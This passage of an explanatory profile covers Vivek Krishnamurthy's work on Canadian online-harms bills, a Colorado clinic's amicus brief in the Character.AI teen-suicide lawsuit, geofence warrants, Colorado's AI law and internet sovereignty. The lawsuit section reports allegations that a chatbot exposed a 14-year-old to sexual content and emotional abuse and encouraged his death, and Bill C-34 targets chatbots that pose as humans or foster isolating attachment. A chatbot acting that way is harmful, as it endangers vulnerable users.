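Krishnamurthy had already joined a separate debate over what online services should do about harmful content. In March 2021 he wrote a newspaper article headlined "Planned social media regulations set a dangerous precedent". The government published its detailed proposal that July and asked for comments. It then cancelled round tables with officials when an election was called, according to *Government Proposal to Fight "Online Harms" Presents Dangers of its Own*, by the Canadian civil liberties coalition ICLMG.

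The proposal covered five kinds of content: hate speech, terrorist content, incitement to violence, child sexual exploitation, and intimate images shared without consent. CIPPIC responded in September with *Overhauling the Online Harms Proposal in Canada* (Stevens and Krishnamurthy, 2021). Yuan Stevens, who was completing the training required of new lawyers, was the main author, and CIPPIC credits Krishnamurthy with "input and assistance".

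The submission objected that it was unclear which services the law would cover. The definition depended on whether a service's "primary purpose" was to let users communicate with each other. Officials said at a briefing that the definition included YouTube but not the travel site TripAdvisor. Yet both sites exist largely to publish what their users contribute, so the wording seemed to cover both or neither. It also missed many websites set up specifically to host intimate images shared without consent.

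Services would have had to block unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. Companies could have been fined up to 5% of their worldwide revenue or $25 million. Stevens and Krishnamurthy expected companies to avoid that risk by removing anything doubtful, including many lawful posts. They thought this would most hurt marginalised groups, whose posts platforms already removed by mistake more often. Even Germany's much-criticised law applied its 24-hour limit only to "manifestly" unlawful content. CIPPIC preferred a duty to act "expeditiously", which gives moderators time to consider hard cases but is less help to someone whose intimate images are spreading quickly.

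The proposal would also have required services to look for harmful content themselves. The government said they would only have to look for content in the five categories. CIPPIC still called this a general duty to monitor, because a service can't find the harmful posts without scanning the others. It also argued that the duty would violate the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which stops governments from treating a platform as the author of its users' posts. Krishnamurthy had studied that part of the agreement in 2020 with Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic.

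CIPPIC worried most about combining those searches with reports to the police. Under one version of the proposal, services would report certain suspected crimes to the police and send Canada's intelligence service reports on terrorism and incitement. Software would probably do much of the sorting, so a misclassified joke could bring someone to the attention of an intelligence agency. CIPPIC wanted to limit mandatory reports to child exploitation material that services found in the ordinary course of business.

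Many others shared these objections. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2021) criticised the 24-hour deadline, the duty to monitor and the reports to police, but thought other parts of the plan needed only adjustment.

### The expert panel and Bill C-63

In 2022 the heritage minister, Pablo Rodriguez, appointed Krishnamurthy to an expert panel on online safety, which held nine workshops that year. Krishnamurthy had criticised the government's earlier plan, and on the panel he helped it write a new one.

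The Government of Canada (2026) later said that the panel's advice informed its approach and ultimately led to Bill C-63, the proposed Online Harms Act. It attributed the advice to the panel as a whole, so its account doesn't show what Krishnamurthy argued for or where the members disagreed.

The government introduced C-63 on 26 February 2024. In *The Global Human Rights Implications of Canada's Online Harms Act*, an article for the Global Network Initiative, Anjum (2024) explained that the bill would hold services accountable for reducing the risk of harmful content. The 2021 proposal had focused more on making them remove particular posts. C-63 combined its rules for platforms with contested changes to criminal and human rights law.

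Krishnamurthy discussed Bill C-63 in March 2024 on a panel at McGill University and on Geist's podcast. His curriculum vitae also lists a *Toronto Star* article from that month about experts' concerns over the bill's approach to hate speech. It gives only the titles of these items, which do not show whether he supported the bill. C-63 died in January 2025, as did AIDA.

### Chatbots and Bill C-34

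In March 2026 a new minister, Marc Miller, brought the experts back to consider AI chatbots, AI companions and other developments since 2022. The Government of Canada named 11 members, including Krishnamurthy, and said it had "reconvened" the group. Krishnamurthy lists the same appointment on his curriculum vitae as a second panel.

Three months later, on 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026), describes the bill as broader than C-63, which focused on social media. C-34 would set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with exemptions, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the law.

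It would also require chatbot operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages suicide, or manipulates users into an attachment that cuts them off from other people. Operators would need emergency measures for users in crisis. Given the timing, the panel may have influenced these rules, but the government could have been planning them already.

CIPPIC (2026) compared the bill with its earlier recommendations, including those from 2021. The table sets out the main points.

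| 2021 proposal | What CIPPIC wanted | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition of the services covered | A broad, neutral definition or a short list, with clear exceptions | Three types of service, with private messaging excluded; regulations will set the user thresholds |
| Blocking within 24 hours for all five kinds of content | "Expeditious" removal | A 24-hour limit, but only for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent |
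| A duty to search for harmful content | No such duty | No general duty; regulations may require technology to stop uploads of child abuse material |
| Reports to police and intelligence | Reports only on child exploitation found in the ordinary course of business | Guidelines on when to notify the RCMP; a later review will consider a binding duty |
| A focus on harmful content alone | Rules on business models and market power too | No rules on targeted advertising or market power |

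C-34 addresses the 2021 objections best on monitoring, since it explicitly does not require operators to search for harmful content. It does worse on scope, because a company still can't tell from the bill whether it has enough users to be covered. Liauw and Krishnamurthy found a similar problem in AIDA.

CIPPIC still opposes the 24-hour limit, even for the two remaining categories. That objection seems weaker than it was in 2021, because child sexual abuse material is usually easy to recognise and quick removal matters a great deal to the people shown. But it can be hard to tell whether someone consented to the sharing of an intimate image. Companies would also still have a strong reason to remove doubtful material, since the maximum fine is 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

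The age limit raises a privacy problem that the 2021 submission did not address. C-34 would make companies destroy the information they collect to check someone's age, but CIPPIC still expects them to choose identity documents and face scans, because those methods are the easiest to defend to a regulator. Adults would probably have to go through the checks too, since companies can't know who is under 16 without checking.

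Krishnamurthy had left CIPPIC three years before it published this assessment, so its views are not necessarily his. It is unclear whether he has commented on C-34. The most relevant work on his April 2026 publication list is a forthcoming chapter, *Legislating the Duty to Act Responsibly: Some Open Questions*, in a book edited by two other members of the panel, Taylor Owen and Heidi Tworek. C-34 also uses the phrase "duty to act responsibly", for the duty to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, but he listed the chapter before the bill appeared.

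The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled the constitutional rights analysis it must prepare for each of its bills. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) identifies freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights C-34 may affect.

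## The Colorado clinic, state AI policy and scholarship on internet sovereignty

In August 2023 Krishnamurthy joined the University of Colorado as an associate professor and succeeded Blake Reid as director of its Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic (TLPC). He told Colorado Law that he had worked with Reid's students on several projects while at earlier institutions and had been consistently impressed by them. He also said he looked forward to working with the school's other clinics, but he did not say why he left Ottawa.

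He appears to still hold both posts. They are listed in his University of Colorado Law School staff profile, *Vivek Krishnamurthy*, which is recent enough to mention his 2026 appointment to the Canadian expert panel. Since 2025 he has also been a senior fellow at the law school's Silicon Flatirons Center.

TLPC was already working for disability rights groups when he arrived. In May 2024 it petitioned the US communications regulator to require companies that automatically caption telephone calls to offer human assistants as an option. The clinic also analysed Pakistani bills on disinformation and online harms for a local human rights group. Krishnamurthy kept advising Canadian institutions, and in October 2024 he wrote a research report on disinformation for the public inquiry into foreign interference in Canadian elections.

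### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that made the app, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app's design had exposed her son to sexual content and emotional abuse, and that the chatbot had encouraged his death. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

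The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone gathered evidence. They argued that the First Amendment barred the claims because the chatbot's output was speech.

On 31 March 2025, TLPC filed an amicus brief for three youth groups: Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. The students' role is much clearer than in the Microsoft Ireland brief. Grigic writes in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that five student attorneys, including Grigic, drafted the brief under Krishnamurthy's supervision, and that two more checked citations and made the final revisions.

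The brief argued that a language model has no intent and nothing to express, because it generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data. It compared this with copyright law, which does not protect work that no human created. If the First Amendment covered such output, the brief warned, courts and legislatures could not deal with the harm it causes. The brief also argued, more cautiously, that the court needed facts about the technology before it could decide. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression* (2025) focused almost entirely on this point and listed what the court should find out, such as who controls the system and how users perceive it.

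Character Technologies replied that the source of the words does not matter. Bomboy (2025) explains in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* that the company relied on listeners' right to receive speech and quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. The company also cited earlier cases in which courts dismissed similar claims against media companies to protect their audiences.

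The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) disputed that nobody expresses anything through a chatbot. It argued that the output can reflect the choices of people who build and use the system, and that without any protection a government might ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a serious problem for the brief's broad claim. The comparison with copyright doesn't solve it, because whether a machine can be an author is a different question from whether people have a right to read what it produces. The request for more facts doesn't depend on either argument.

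Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. She also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology. The app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

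In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman says the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, and that the real question was who was speaking. He also rejects her distinction between design and expression, because he considers an app's design part of what its developer expresses. The free speech group FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

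The ruling gave the youth groups the delay they had asked for, but that outcome is hard to attribute to their brief. The judge drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that the groups had also cited. But Garcia's own lawyers had argued that chatbots have no intentions, and the judge could have reached the same result without any outside brief.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury heard the evidence. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The case ended without a final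 ruling on whether chatbot output is speech.

### A model law for geofence warrants

TLPC's next big project concerned geofence warrants. Police usually have a suspect when they seek an ordinary warrant, but a geofence warrant requires a company to identify every device that was in a given place at a given time. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that police have used these warrants to investigate homicides, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows.

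In the best-known case, *Chatrie*, the warrant covered one hour and everything within 150 metres of a point, an area of about 71,000 square metres, or 13 American football fields. Most people whose phones appear in such a search have no connection to the crime other than being nearby.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that joined EFF's brief in the Garcia case, asked TLPC to write a model policy that states could enact. *Geofence Warrants* (Krishnamurthy, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) started from the three-step process Google had developed, since Google received most of the requests. It added a preliminary step and put a court in charge of the later ones.

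| Stage | Google's process | TLPC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warrant | Nothing | A subpoena for the number of devices in the area |
| Anonymous location data | A warrant | A warrant, only for the most serious crimes and when ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous |
| More data on selected devices | A police request, with no further court approval | A court order, if there are reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material |
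| Account holders' names and email addresses | A police request, with no further court approval | A new warrant, with probable cause to believe the device belongs to the offender |

Suppose someone sets two fires within an hour, in different parts of a town. The police draw a small fence around each site, leaving out the streets between them. Through a subpoena, they learn that 40 devices were near the first fire, 60 near the second, and only two near both. A judge then grants a warrant for the anonymous data. With a court order, the police follow those two devices for a little longer and find that one was moving along a bus route. They need a new warrant to learn who owns the other, and must delete data that can no longer help identify the offender.

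Judges would also consider how crowded the area was and whether it included homes, clinics or places of worship. Police could not use the identities to investigate unrelated crimes. Each year the state would publish how many searches led to arrests and roughly how many uninvolved people they had affected.

The preliminary count is the most original part of the policy, and it would give judges a number where they now have to guess. But a company may have to search everyone's records to produce it, and the police would need only a subpoena, which is easier to get than a warrant. The final step would be a problem when police want to identify a witness, because they could not show probable cause to believe that the witness's phone belonged to the offender.

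As TLPC published the policy, Google was moving users' location histories from its own servers to their phones. Press reports gave 9 June 2025 as the final date for the move, the same day that *Tech Policy Press* published Krishnamurthy's article about the proposal. Colorado Law reprinted the article as *A Model Framework for Regulating Geofence Warrants*. After Google's change, the policy would still apply to telephone companies, app developers and other firms with similar data. It would not stop police from buying location data from brokers, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues said needed separate legislation.

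Courts disagreed at the time about whether these warrants were lawful. One federal appeals court had held them unconstitutional, while a panel of another had ruled that a limited request was not a "search", so the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches did not apply. The Supreme Court settled the second point on 29 June 2026, holding by six votes to three in *Chatrie* that police had conducted a search when they obtained the data from Google, because people reasonably expect their phone's location to be private (Defender Services Office, *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment*, 2026).

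TLPC had taken the same view of what counts as a search. But the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant was sufficiently justified and specific. The model policy addresses those questions, so it remains useful to legislators, though it is unclear whether any state has taken it up. The ruling may also lead to challenges to the preliminary count. However, police would receive only a total, and a court might well decide that it reveals nothing private about anyone.

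### The Colorado task force and the AI law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the organisations using them, to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but indicated it needed rewriting, after technology companies and investors said it threatened innovation and jobs.

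The legislature also converted an existing task force on facial recognition into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which was to recommend protections for consumers and workers. Polis appointed Krishnamurthy to it. The 26 members included four legislators, business representatives, consumer advocates and another Colorado law professor, Margot Kaminski. The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

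Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how much the members and outside groups agreed on them. They agreed on only a handful of minor changes. Agreement seemed possible on a clearer definition of the decisions the law covered and on when companies should assess a system's impact. Other changes depended on one another. For example, industry and public interest groups might agree on a definition of "algorithmic discrimination" only if they also settled what companies had to do to prevent it.

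The group made no substantive recommendations on the most important disputes, including how much care companies should have to take, whether businesses with fewer than 50 employees should keep their exemption, and whether a company should get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acted. The report was useful for understanding the disagreements but gave legislators little help in resolving them.

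It does not attribute positions to individual members or list Krishnamurthy among the presenters. His own list of publications includes nothing from 2025 about the law. His earlier criticism of Canada's AI bill suggests that he would want clear duties and strong enforcement, but it doesn't show what he argued for in Colorado.

Legislators twice failed to amend the law in 2025. In May, the attorney general recommended delaying it by a year if they could not fix its problems in time (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). Polis then formed a smaller group, with 19 voting members and no legislators or lobbyists, according to The Gazette (2025). Krishnamurthy's curriculum vitae lists only the earlier appointment.

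The federal government also opposed the law, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. News From The States found that, with one exception, the bill was virtually identical to the draft the smaller group had released in March. The new law therefore draws much more on that group's work than on the work of the group Krishnamurthy served on.

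SB 26-189 covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers rights, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. The task force had failed to agree on what that duty should involve. Dropping it makes the law easier to follow, but people who suspect discrimination will have to rely more on what companies tell them and on other anti-discrimination laws.

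The 2024 law never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported in *A view from DC* on 20 November that its replacement was still due to start on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office had published draft rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules.

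### From the law of the sea to internet traffic

State laws like Colorado's raise the question of how much of a worldwide network any one government should control, a recurring theme in Krishnamurthy's scholarship. In the Microsoft Ireland brief, he had compared cloud data with ships. *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, published in 2025, develops that comparison into a theory of what states may do online.

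Most governments and international lawyers think that sovereignty applies online as it does offline. The cables, servers and users are all on some state's territory, so that state has authority over them. Krishnamurthy accepts that this is the prevailing view of current law, but he objects that sovereignty over territory is almost unlimited. A government can use it to cut its national network off from the rest of the world, and current international law has no adequate safeguard against that. Democracies have endorsed this doctrine even though they have promised to keep the internet free, open and global.

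The law of the sea divides authority differently. A coastal state has sovereignty over the waters within 12 nautical miles of its shore, but it must let foreign ships pass peacefully. Farther out, it has only "sovereign rights" for particular purposes, such as controlling fishing up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and it generally can't stop other countries' ships from sailing there. No state has sovereignty over the high seas.

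Krishnamurthy wants states to have similar layers of authority online, limited by the rights of other states and their people. A government might have extensive power over a local service for its own residents and much less over a foreign website that a few of them visit. The difficulty is deciding how close an online service is to a state. At sea, states measure from the coast, but online they would first have to agree on an equivalent, and they might disagree about that as much as they now disagree about sovereignty.

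Krishnamurthy (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *The Internet and the Lost Law of Transit*. For centuries, international law has required states to let foreign people and goods cross their territory on journeys that begin and end elsewhere. Krishnamurthy treats this as a right that limits sovereignty, not a favour the state may withdraw. He draws six core principles from four centuries of transit law and argues that the internet lacks the same protection because of a historical accident. In his view, a state that hosts infrastructure the whole world uses has responsibilities to the rest of the world.

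Suppose a doctor in one country sends a scan to a hospital in another, and the data travels through a cable in a third. After a quarrel with the doctor's government, the third country orders its cable operator to drop all traffic between the other two. The network may reroute the scan, probably over a slower path, but if there is no other path, the scan won't arrive.

Today the third country can rely on its authority over an operator on its own soil, and no doctrine of transit limits that authority. Under Krishnamurthy's proposal, it would have to let the data through, much as states must let ships through an international strait such as Hormuz. It could still regulate the services its own residents use, so the protection would be limited. If the government blocked a foreign news site for its own people, transit law would not help them, because their traffic ends inside the country.

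A government could object that it never agreed to such limits. *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* quotes the standard rule that international obligations depend on states' consent, and Krishnamurthy says there that he is arguing for what the law should become. The history of transit shows that states have accepted similar limits before, which makes the proposal more realistic, but agreeing to let ships or goods pass does not commit them to doing the same for data. Even if the internet was left out by accident, states would still have to correct that by treaty or by changing their practice.

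Many might have good reason to do so, since their own data also crosses other countries. A state that controls an important cable route and depends little on its neighbours would have much less to gain, but its agreement would matter most.

A harder objection is security, since governments will say that they must be able to stop cyberattacks and espionage passing through their networks. Under maritime law, a state may temporarily suspend foreign ships' passage near its coast when its security requires it, but not through an international strait. Applying the rule for straits would give the internet more protection, though few governments would accept it without an exception for attacks in progress. A broad exception would let a government block almost anything by calling it a threat. Such claims would also be difficult to check, because much internet traffic is encrypted and an operator cannot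 see what it carries.

Krishnamurthy's next article, *The Sovereign AI Myth*, is due to appear in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*. It deals with a different sense of "sovereignty". *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* notes that some people use the word for a state's power to regulate and others for its independence from foreign suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, for example, described replacing Microsoft Windows with a version of Linux as a gain in digital sovereignty. "Sovereign AI" usually refers to this kind of independence. Lawfare reports that by January 2026 more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 projects to build AI capabilities free of foreign control.

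Krishnamurthy presented earlier versions of the article in 2025 as *The Trouble with AI Sovereignty*. Both titles express scepticism, but neither indicates whether he thinks such independence is impossible, too expensive or the wrong goal.
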